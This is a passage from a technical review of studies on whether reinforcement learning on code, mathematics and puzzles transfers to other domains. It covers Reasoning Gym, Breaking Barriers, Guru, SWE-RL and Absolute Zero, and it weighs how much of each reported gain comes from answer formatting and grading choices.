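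This is the best direct evidence that training on one subject can improve more than the presentation of answers in another. However, the analysis counts every error that is not a format error as a "reasoning error", including unfinished answers and answers that repeat the same few characters. It rules out bad formatting as the main cause, but it does not separate better mathematics from less repetition and fewer unfinished answers. The base model did have trouble finishing its answers on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests. It hit the length limit in 25.6% of its responses, compared with at most 3.2% for the trained models with reported figures.

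The error analysis also covers only mathematics, and the programming scores show a different pattern. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the model trained with checked answers scored 7.3% on HumanEval, down from 58.5%. After five passes it scored 81.1%. Programming ability would not disappear and return this way, and the researchers attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

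The effect of formatting is even clearer in the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training, well below the smaller model, and between 84.8% and 90.2% afterwards. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, it often wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break. Converting these characters before scoring raised its result from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. The gain of more than 50 points on HumanEval is therefore unlikely to be mostly new programming skill. The experiment shows a transfer effect in mathematics that remains after a check for formatting, but formatting probably inflates the effect in code a great deal.

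Suppose RL on programming problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79%. The gain would not show that code was the cause, because chat prompts produce the same rise. Only the part of a gain that exceeds what an unrelated training run produces from the same checkpoint is evidence of transfer from code, and Mistral's experiment did not include such a run.

Harder tests may leave more room for such a difference. On AIME, averaged over three years of the contest, mathematics training with checked answers raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, and chat training raised it to 11.7%. So about 4 of the 6.6 points gained did not require mathematics training, and the other 2.6 or so may have. Even those 2.6 points are uncertain, because two runs of one mixed setup that differed only in random seed scored 1.5 points apart, at 14.4% and 12.9%.

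A general gain also does not appear in every model. When the researchers repeated four of their setups on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its HumanEval score started at 54.9% and ended between 54.3% and 56.7%. This model was already trained to follow instructions and comes from a different family, and either fact could explain why its score changed so little.

### Puzzles that resemble programs

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a much stronger effect of algorithmic training on mathematics. Their library, which the *GlyphBench* experiments used as a test, generates puzzles automatically and checks the answers with a program. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the score on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%, on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2% and on arithmetic from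 29.6% to 45.2%. Training on algebra had a smaller effect on the algorithmic score, which rose from 13.5% to 20.7%.

Stojanovski and colleagues take this to mean that skill at following procedures generalizes across mathematical subjects. Another column of the same table weakens that reading, because a model trained on game puzzles gained 21.8 points in algebra, three quarters of the 29.1 that algorithmic training added. Game training was the least successful of the categories at improving performance on its own tasks. Its reward levelled off early, and in a separate experiment it raised the score on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%. A model that learned so little about games presumably had not acquired a deep skill that it could apply to algebra.

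Learning the answer format may again explain the gain. Training gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and a further 0.2 for proper formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues say that rewards rose sharply at the start because the models learned the format. The reported test scores count only correct answers, but a correct answer gets no credit if the checker cannot find it. The starting score of 0.8% in geometry, like the 0.27% on ZebraLogic, may therefore partly reflect formatting failures. Geometry is still the better evidence for an effect specific to algorithmic training, which added 22.3 points there, while game training added only 6.0. If both runs taught the format equally well, the 16-point difference came from something particular to the algorithmic puzzles.

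The gain also depends on the model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two instruct models on the library's mathematical puzzles and tested them on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, so a difference in instruction training cannot explain the gap. This result also makes model family a more likely reason for Llama's small gains in the chat and mathematics experiments.

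The gains in algebra are weak evidence about code RL, however, because algorithmic puzzles differ from programming problems. In a puzzle, the model carries out the procedure itself, in words, for one case. When the task is to spell a word backwards, for example, the model has to keep track of every letter, and the checker compares its answer with the correct one. In code RL, the model writes general instructions that must work on inputs it has never seen, and the computer carries them out. A model can write a correct program to reverse a word and still make mistakes when it reverses a long word itself. Puzzle training exercises the step-by-step execution that algebra needs, while an execution reward lets the model leave that work to the computer. Reasoning Gym has a separate category for code, but the transfer table includes no model trained on it. The CodeI/O tasks behind the *ROSS* results,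 in which the model predicts a program's inputs and outputs, are also closer to algorithmic puzzles than to writing software.

Logic puzzles, like algebra problems, end in a short answer, while programming problems end in a program. Li and colleagues' results for their base model show how much this difference could matter. Training on mathematics problems raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.6 points. Training on two different sets of logic puzzles raised it by 12.0 and 12.6 points, for transfer ratios of 0.61 and 0.64, while training on code lowered it by 5.6 points, a ratio of −0.29. Logic puzzles contain no more mathematics than programming problems do, and probably less, but they gave the base model practice at reasoning in words and then stating a result that a simple checker could read.

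## From structured to unstructured domains: Breaking Barriers and Guru

Mathematics problems, logic puzzles and contest programs have answers that follow from fixed rules. Questions in law, finance or medicine depend more on background knowledge and on judgment about incomplete information. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from reinforcement learning extend to such questions. They call mathematics and code structured domains and the rest unstructured, or knowledge-intensive. In the version revised in March 2026, they conclude that gains carry over between mathematics and code but generalize inconsistently to other domains and can disappear when a task needs a different pattern of reasoning.

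Seven of their 16 tests cover programming. Four cover mathematics: AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GSM8K (a large set of school word problems). The other five are LegalBench for law, FinBench for finance, PubMedQA and MedQA for medicine, and TabFact, where the model checks statements against tables.

### Existing models and their starting points

The paper's observational study compares 18 public models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. Hu and colleagues began with 466 models on Hugging Face and confirmed that 31 of them had been trained with reinforcement learning. They kept 12 small ones with published training data, then added one more model and the larger versions of the models they had chosen. Five of the 18 were trained on code alone.

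For each domain, the study reports an average gain in which every test counts in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t (A_t - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t}$$

Here $B_t$ and $A_t$ are the accuracy on test $t$ before and after training, $N_t$ is the number of questions, and $R_t$ is the number of times the model took the test (16 for AIME and AMC, once for the others). The researchers then applied the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard way to combine comparisons from several separate groups. It gives a single odds ratio for the domain:

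$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t A_t (1 - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t B_t (1 - A_t)}$$

An odds ratio above 1 means improvement. If accuracy on a single test rises from 50% to 60%, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5. The significance test does not account for variation between training runs.

On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere, but results varied very widely, especially for code. Hu and colleagues report that models trained only on code gained an average of 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. The programming average comes from just three models, whose scores changed by +4.6, −6.3 and +30.1 points. The last is a 7-billion-parameter model from Absolute Zero, a project in which models practice on tasks they set themselves.

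That model scored 11.4% on GSM8K and 0.5% on MBPP before training, and 80.1% and 76.8% after. A programming model that fails 199 of 200 simple Python exercises is probably formatting its answers badly, so much of the apparent transfer is likely better formatting. The same model's LegalBench score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, which is hard to attribute to a loss of legal reasoning. The other two models lost an average of 0.8 points in programming and gained about 3.5 in mathematics.

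### One subject per training run

Public models differ in their data, algorithms and length of training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its much larger R1. They trained one copy on code, one on mathematics and one on knowledge questions, each with 40,000 problems and the same GRPO settings. In the code run, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. For the knowledge run, they removed questions about mathematics or code and questions that only required recalling a fact.

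One of the public models, DeepCoder-1.5B, started from the same checkpoint as the three controlled runs and was trained only on code, so its scores can be compared with theirs.

| Test | Starting model | Code run | Mathematics run | Knowledge run | DeepCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 29.6 | 31.9 | 32.3 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
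| GSM8K | 74.7 | 70.0 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 58.0 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 71.4 |

The code run did not improve mathematics. Under the paper's weighting, its four mathematics scores fell by about 2.1 points overall, while the mathematics run gained about 3.1, which gives a transfer ratio of roughly −0.7. Another table in the paper conflicts with this figure and implies a loss of only 0.15 points, with an odds ratio of 0.98 that is not significantly different from 1. Transfer from mathematics to code was better. The mathematics run raised scores on most of the programming tests, including HumanEval by 3.7 points and MBPP by 4.0.

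However, the code run did not consistently improve coding. It raised the score on the programming test BigCodeBench from 11.2% to 25.3%, but HumanEval fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, and a test of olympiad problems fell from 5.2% to zero. A score of exactly zero suggests a problem with the form or length of the answers. DeepCoder, trained from the same starting model, gained between 2.8 and 10.1 points on each of the four mathematics tests. Hu and colleagues took their GRPO settings from DeepCoder, so the difference probably lies in the data, the amount of training or their 8,192-token limit. Their run therefore does not show that code training cannot help this model with mathematics.

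Breaking Barriers reports a statistically significant overall loss on the knowledge tests for the code run. The model's score fell 4.8 points on FinBench, the finance test, barely changed in law, and rose on one medical test but fell on the other. The mathematics and knowledge runs moved in the same direction as the code run on FinBench and both medical tests. The model trained on knowledge questions lost 10.6 points on FinBench, more than twice as much as the code-trained one. These losses therefore seem to come from applying this kind of training to this model, whatever the subject.

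This also means that we can't calculate a useful transfer ratio from code to law, finance or medicine here, because the ratio divides by the gain from direct training, and that gain was not positive. The knowledge run did learn something, as its average training reward rose by 71%. Hu and colleagues argue that unstructured tasks differ so much from each other that skill at some does not carry over to the rest. Another possibility is that a model with 1.5 billion parameters knows too little law or medicine for better reasoning to make much difference.

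DeepCoder-1.5B is the paper's main evidence that code training can help in knowledge-heavy domains. It gained on four of the five tests, including 3.1 points in law and 6.0 in finance, and had a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.18 across everything outside programming. But DeepCoder-14B fell from 72.0% to 50.0% on FinBench and changed by a point or less on the other four. Its scores also fell on several programming tests, so the cap of about 16,000 tokens per answer may have cut off some of its longer reasoning.

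All of these differences may be unreliable. A second mathematics-trained copy, saved after one pass through the data in a longer run, scored 72.6% on MATH500, compared with 87.1% for the main copy. But the second copy did better on GSM8K and AMC, so its lower MATH500 score is more likely due to a change in grading or test conditions than to a loss of mathematical skill. If conditions varied that much, a five-point change on FinBench is weak evidence of a change in ability.

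The researchers checked their conclusion with a different training algorithm and a different starting model, but only for mathematics training. One of these checks produced an exception. After training on mathematics alone, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 20.1% to 53.5% on MedQA, while its LegalBench score changed by no more than 0.2 points. The 33-point gain in medicine is again probably mostly about how the model presents its answers, but it shows that a rule about "knowledge domains" describes the individual results poorly.

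### Six domains in Guru

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers more combinations of training and test domains. Its dataset, Guru, contains about 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems include ordering puzzles, logic grids and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with colored squares. In the simulation problems, the model predicts the inputs or outputs of Python programs without running them. The table problems require it to find and combine numbers from tables.

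For the transfer experiment, the researchers drew 3,000 problems from each domain, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on each set, and tested every copy in all six domains. The table below shows, for each target domain, the gain in points from training on code, the gain from training on the target domain itself, and the average gain from training on one of the other four.

| Target domain | Code training | Direct training | Transfer ratio from code | Average of the other four sources |
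|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.9 | 17.0 | 0.35 | 11.8 |
| Science | 7.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Logic | 1.0 | 25.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Simulation | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| Tables | 3.7 | 23.2 | 0.16 | 4.4 |

Code training raised the mathematics score by 5.9 points, but training on tables raised it by 11.5, on simulation by 13.4 and on science by 16.5. Only logic training produced a smaller gain than code, by a tenth of a point. As far as this experiment shows, none of the gain in mathematics requires programming. Science is the only target where code training beat the average of the other sources. The ratio of 1.9 there is unreliable, because direct training added few points and the science test had only 200 questions, giving each score a standard error of about 3 points.

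Cheng and colleagues distinguish mathematics, code and science from logic, simulation and tables. In their account, models improve easily in the first three with almost any reinforcement learning, because they saw a lot of this material in pretraining. The other three are rarer in pretraining, they argue, so a model has to train on problems from each of those domains to improve in it.

The figures fit this account well for mathematics and logic, but less well for code and tables. Measured in points gained, programming (the common domain) and tables (the rare one) benefited almost equally from training elsewhere, with average gains of 4.2 and 4.3 points over the five outside sources. Tables look harder to improve from outside only because direct training adds much more there, 23.2 points compared with 9.3 for programming.

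The experiment is partly protected against the format effects that complicate results with base models. The researchers trained each copy until its test accuracy stopped rising, used the same system prompt throughout, and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, which follows instructions better before training. They report a very similar pattern in the larger model, although training on other domains helped its table results somewhat more. But they also picked the checkpoint with the best average score on the test tasks, which tends to inflate the scores of every run, and they do not report repeated training runs, so a difference of one or two points in the grid is weak evidence.

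### Shared pattern or familiar material?

Hu and colleagues say that transfer depends on whether the source and target domains share a pattern of reasoning, while Cheng and colleagues say that it depends on how familiar the model already is with the target domain from pretraining. Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about code.

| Transfer from code to | If shared patterns matter | If pretraining exposure matters | Evidence |
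|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A gain, larger than from dissimilar subjects | A gain, and from almost any subject | Cheng and colleagues: 5.9 points from code, 11.5 from tables |
| Logic puzzles | A clear gain | Little or no gain | Cheng and colleagues: 1.0 point, compared with 25.4 from direct training |
| Law | Little or no gain | Probably a gain | Hu and colleagues: 0.5 points in the controlled run, 3.1 for DeepCoder-1.5B |

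Hu and colleagues did try to measure patterns of reasoning. They took 1,470 questions from their tests, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve them, and had GPT-4o label each step of the solutions, for example as setting up the problem, planning, carrying out a step or checking. They then compared how often each label appeared in each domain, using the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J(P, Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

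Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of steps with label $i$ in the two domains, and the divergence is zero when the shares are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. On this measure, law, finance and medicine are about as far from code as any other domain in the study.

However, the distance between two subjects is the same in both directions, so it cannot alone explain why the mathematics run helped code but the code run did not help mathematics. Similarly, the knowledge run significantly improved mathematics, while the mathematics run lowered the overall knowledge score. The researchers suggest that mathematics is more fundamental than programming and that unstructured reasoning contains structured reasoning. These explanations fit the results, but they do not follow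 from the distances.

Exposure explains the gains in mathematics better than shared patterns do. Both predict that training on code helps mathematics, but shared patterns also predict that code helps more than less similar subjects do. In Guru, code helped less than tables, and in the controlled runs of *Breaking Barriers* it helped less than knowledge questions. Shared patterns could still explain the Guru result if tables are more similar to mathematics than code is. Table questions often involve arithmetic, and nobody has measured the divergence between them and mathematics problems.

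The results on logic puzzles also support the exposure explanation. These puzzles have fixed rules and answers that follow step by step, so they fit Hu and colleagues' description of a structured task, but code training added only one point. (Li and colleagues found a 31-point gain on logic grids after training a similar base model on code, but format probably explains most of it.) The simulation results are even harder for the shared-pattern view to explain. Predicting what a Python program will do is about as close to programming as a task can be without writing a program, but code training added 1.5 points, compared with 8.0 from direct training. The view holds only if writing programs and tracing them count as different patterns, which is reasonable but makes it harder to predict which tasks share a pattern.

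Difficulty could also explain why training on other domains helps some domains more than others. Cheng and colleagues found that within mathematics and code, such training helped easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval much more than AIME or LiveCodeBench. Gains were smallest on the tests with the lowest starting scores, including ARC-AGI and the simulation task. AIME and MATH500 are both mathematics tests, so exposure to mathematics in general cannot explain the difference between them. If the unfamiliar domains are also the hard ones, comparing results by domain cannot separate the effects of exposure and difficulty.

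The difficulty of the training data also affected the amount of transfer. Training on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range led to an AIME score 5.9 points higher but a HumanEval score 9.2 points lower. Neither explanation predicts this difference, because the source and target subjects were the same in both cases. A single code run on problems of one difficulty level therefore does not show how much code can help a given target.

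Some evidence for exposure comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on all six domains. On AIME, the base model caught up when both had about 64 attempts, which suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On logic grids, the trained model kept its advantage, which suggests it had learned something new. At 32 billion parameters, however, the trained model also stayed ahead on AIME, so the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar subjects was less clear.

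Nobody has tested the exposure explanation directly, since that would require counting how much mathematics, logic and law a model saw in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues call it a hypothesis. In *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, Cheng says "we assume" that heavy pretraining on mathematics explains why mathematics behaves differently from logic. A good test would use a model with public pretraining data and compare subjects of similar difficulty that appear in that data at very different rates.

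The prediction for law is the least certain. Legal text is common on the web, so if exposure drives transfer, training on almost anything should easily bring out legal reasoning. But a model's training data may include many court judgments and very few worked answers to legal questions, in which case exposure would predict little transfer. The controlled run changed the LegalBench score by only half a point, but this is weak evidence for the shared-pattern view because training on knowledge questions lowered the score by 0.2. Guru has no legal or medical domain, and its nearest equivalent is science, where code training added 7.2 points, as exposure would predict. However, the paper's sample science question involves finding the current gain of a transistor, so at least part of that test is closer to calculation than to legal interpretation.

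Shared patterns would be easier to judge if researchers tracked them during training instead of measuring them in another model's finished solutions. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues do this for a 7-billion-parameter model whose later training used only puzzles. To study transfer to mathematics, they sort the model's reasoning into nine kinds of step and track how these combine as training proceeds. The same method could show whether code training changes how a model approaches a legal question.

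A third possible explanation is the training method. Huan and colleagues found that models transfer better when they learn from their own answers, whether or not the feedback comes from reinforcement learning. Every run in *Breaking Barriers* and Guru's transfer experiment used this method, so it could explain why so many unrelated sources helped with mathematics, but not why code helped with one target more than another.

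All the controlled runs were short by the standards of large developers. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 625 steps, and Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 problems per domain with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Longer training might reveal slower forms of transfer, and DeepCoder-1.5B's gains give some support to that possibility. But when Hu and colleagues trained for longer on mathematics, the average decline outside mathematics grew from 0.3 points after 100 steps to 1.5 after 1,200, while the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7.

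## Code-only training with broad reported gains: SWE-RL and Absolute Zero

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) reported wider gains from a longer run on a larger model. The team, most of it at Meta, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, for 1,600 steps using only repairs to real software. They reported improvement on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general knowledge. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce prepared answers word for word, reportedly got worse on average.

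### A reward for resembling the human fix

The training data came from GitHub, where developers propose changes to a project as pull requests. Wei and colleagues gathered 24 million accepted pull requests, filtered them to about 11 million, and picked out high-quality ones that fixed a reported bug. For each problem, the model received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, including some that needed no change. It reasoned about the bug and then wrote its edits, which a program scored as follows:

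$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{model's patch}, \text{developer's patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity is a number between 0 and 1, computed with Python's standard tool for comparing text. This makes the reward verifiable, but it is not an execution reward, because SWE-RL did not run the code during training. Many old projects have no working environment, and running the rest takes a lot of compute.

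The reward can score a wrong fix above a correct one. Suppose a developer fixed a bug by writing `if n >= 0:`, where `n` is a whole number. In Python's comparison with that line, the equivalent fix `if n > -1:` scores 0.8, while the incorrect `if n == 0:` scores 0.9. The real reward compares whole patches instead of single lines, but it can make the same error, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may discourage correct alternatives.

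SWE-RL therefore can't show whether learning to write working programs improves other skills. Its model could earn a high reward by predicting what developers tend to write, which is closer to imitation than passing the tests in Mistral's training was. But the reward depended only on the patch, so the model still had to produce its own reasoning.

Much of the gain in software repair itself may also come from better formatting. When Wei and colleagues told each model which files to fix and gave it one attempt, the original Llama wrote an edit in a usable format for only 12.2% of issues and solved 5.4%. The reinforcement-trained model wrote a usable edit for 95.6% and solved 34.8%. Among usable edits, 44% of the original model's worked, compared with 36% of the trained model's. The original probably managed the format mostly on easier issues, so the trained model's lower rate doesn't mean training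 made it worse at repairs.

### Scores outside issue repair

HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval, and BigCodeBench-Hard tests programs that use existing software libraries. In CRUXEval, the model works out the input or output of a short Python function. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Test | Original Llama | Supervised version | Reinforcement-trained version |
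|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, finding the input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, finding the output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, relaxed format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

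The paper's abstract overstates these results. It lists library use among the improved skills, but neither library score changed. The general knowledge score rose by a third of a point, and the gain on HumanEval+ was six of its 164 problems.

The gain in mathematics depends heavily on how answers are graded. The strict rule required answers to follow the word "Answer:", and only the reinforcement-trained model consistently used that format. When Wei and colleagues also accepted boxed answers, the original model's score rose to 70.9 and the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8.

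The same change in grading turns the supervised model's loss of 9.2 points in mathematics into a gain of 0.8. This also undermines the claim that supervised training lowered average performance, because the model's average change across the five kinds of task is a loss of 1.3 points with strict mathematics grading but a gain of 0.7 with relaxed grading. The model did score lower on function writing, library use and general knowledge, but it retained its ability to do mathematics.

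The largest gains, on CRUXEval, are harder to dismiss. They are also much larger than the 1.5 points that code training added in Guru on predicting what programs do, possibly because SWE-RL's model had to read and understand whole files of existing code, while contest problems require writing code from scratch. But supervised training improved output prediction by 13.2 points, almost as much as the 13.6 points from reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for this gain.

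The two versions differed in training data as well as training method. The supervised version learned from synthetic edits that the original Llama had written using the real pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data. Testing whether the method itself matters would require training both versions on the same problems.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Huan and colleagues ran such an experiment, but with mathematics instead of code. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used about 47,000 problems. For supervised training, they had the larger Qwen3-32B write solutions and kept those with correct final answers. They trained one model on solutions that included long thinking, another on solutions without it, and a third on the same problems by reinforcement learning.

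| Average over four tests | Starting model | Supervised, with thinking | Supervised, without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

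Whether training on mathematics helped with code depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7 to 40.6, while supervised training on solutions that included thinking lowered it to 21.9. The two methods differed most on tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the starting model scored 69.2, the reinforcement-trained model 70.0 and the supervised models about 42.

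Some of these losses again come from answer format. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up facts, the supervised models scored 2.3 and 3.3. Guessing would score about 50, so these models must have given answers the grader couldn't use. The starting model's 35.7 is also below chance. The drop on IFEval is more convincing evidence of a real loss, because IFEval tests whether a model answers in the requested way.

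Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 public models. On the paper's index for tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised models they list did worse than their starting models, and five of the six reinforcement-trained models did better. The difference may partly reflect the starting models. All six reinforcement-trained models started from base models, while seven of the nine supervised models started from instruct models, which have much more instruction-following ability to lose.

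The researchers measured how much training had changed each model's next-word predictions from those of the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised training without thinking. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-trained model produced 14 words or word pieces that the starting model would have ranked differently. A supervised model produced 158, including many repetitions of "Wait".

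Another of their measurements fits less well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the models' internal activations shifted by nearly the same amount after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after supervised training with thinking (38.2). Yet the two models' average scores on these tasks were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively, so the size of the shift, at least as measured this way, does not account for the loss in performance.

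In the version published at ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it generates during training, rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a model writes $N$ answers, of which $N_+$ are correct, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. REINFORCE, the most basic reinforcement learning method of this kind, raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, so the wrong answers drop out:

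$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i) = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y_i$, and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the loss that supervised training on the correct answers would reduce. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that both methods push the model in the same direction. GRPO differs slightly because it also lowers the probability of wrong answers.

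The answers also need to be generated during training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own short, correct answers to shorten its reasoning. The model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy on MATH500 held steady when it kept generating new answers as it learned, but accuracy fell substantially when it learned from a fixed set of its earlier answers. The experiment did not measure the loss of unrelated skills.

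Why should a model's own answers protect its other skills? One explanation starts from the penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, as *Retaining by Doing* (2025) sets out, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r$ the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$. The original model's preferences remain part of the target, so two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds. In supervised training on a teacher's answers, the target is the teacher, and the original model's preferences have no place in it.

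The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Huan and colleagues switched it off and their reinforcement-trained model still changed very little. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a task usually has many good solutions, and that a model learning from its own answers tends to settle on one close to where it began, even without a penalty. In their experiments, how much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task.

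If this is right, code RL may do little damage to other skills simply because the model learns from its own attempts. RL on mathematics or puzzles would have the same advantage, and it would not explain why other skills improve.

### The objection that supervised training stopped too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some of the damage comes from ending supervised training too soon. They trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, their results were similar to those of Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in mathematics, limited gains in code and science, and losses in instruction following. When they continued for eight passes, many scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting level. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, and IFEval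 from 64.2 to 68.9.

Answer length followed a similar pattern. Early in training, the models wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, and scores tended to be lowest when answers were longest. Later answers were shorter and more accurate. Huan and colleagues stopped supervised training after 1.5 passes to match their reinforcement learning run, so they may have tested their supervised models when scores were near their lowest.

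Matching the number of passes also meant that the two methods trained on very different numbers of solutions. The supervised model trained on about 70,000. The reinforcement learning run generated 16 answers each time it used a problem, or roughly 1.1 million in total if its batch size of 512 is the number of problems per batch. However, if the solutions for supervised training come from a strong teacher model, that model has to generate them first.

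The recovery doesn't happen everywhere. Qwen3-8B-Base gained only 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench after the full eight passes. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, from a different family, still scored 4.2 points lower on IFEval than before. Training on lower-quality solutions cut the 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 20.4. Ren and colleagues found that long-thinking data also made models more likely to answer harmful requests. They did not train a reinforcement learning version for comparison, so their results weaken the case against supervised training but don't show that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning.

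They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 programming solutions with long thinking and no mathematics problems. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 60.3, compared with 66.0 after training on mathematics solutions. The transfer ratio was 0.89 from code to mathematics and 0.60 from mathematics to code, whereas transfer is usually stronger from mathematics to code.

Programming may not account for most of the gain. Training on solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised the same AIME score to 41.7, although the puzzles are far simpler than the contest problems. These datasets share written reasoning in which a stronger model tries an approach, checks it and backtracks. Code RL has no stronger model to learn from, so the 0.89 can't be used to predict what an execution reward would teach.

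### Puzzles that the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to invent programming puzzles and solve them, with no teacher and no human-written problems. The model starts with one example, a program that returns its input. The system runs every program the model proposes in Python and rejects any that crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives a different result when run again.

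Every puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles the sum of a list, the input [1, 2, 4] gives the output 14.

- **Deduction:** the model sees the program and [1, 2, 4], and has to predict 14.
- **Abduction:** the model sees the program and 14, and has to find an input that produces it. [7] is also right, because Python runs the program on the answer and checks the result.
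- **Induction:** the model sees a few examples, such as [1, 2, 4] → 14 and [5] → 10, with a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests it on examples that the model has not seen.

The model earns 1 for a correct solution, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. For inventing a puzzle, its reward depends on $s$, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

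$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for inventing a puzzle is 0.25 if the model solves it in 6 of 8 attempts, 0.75 if it succeeds in 2, and zero if it succeeds in none or all 8. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for a puzzle that the model solves just once.

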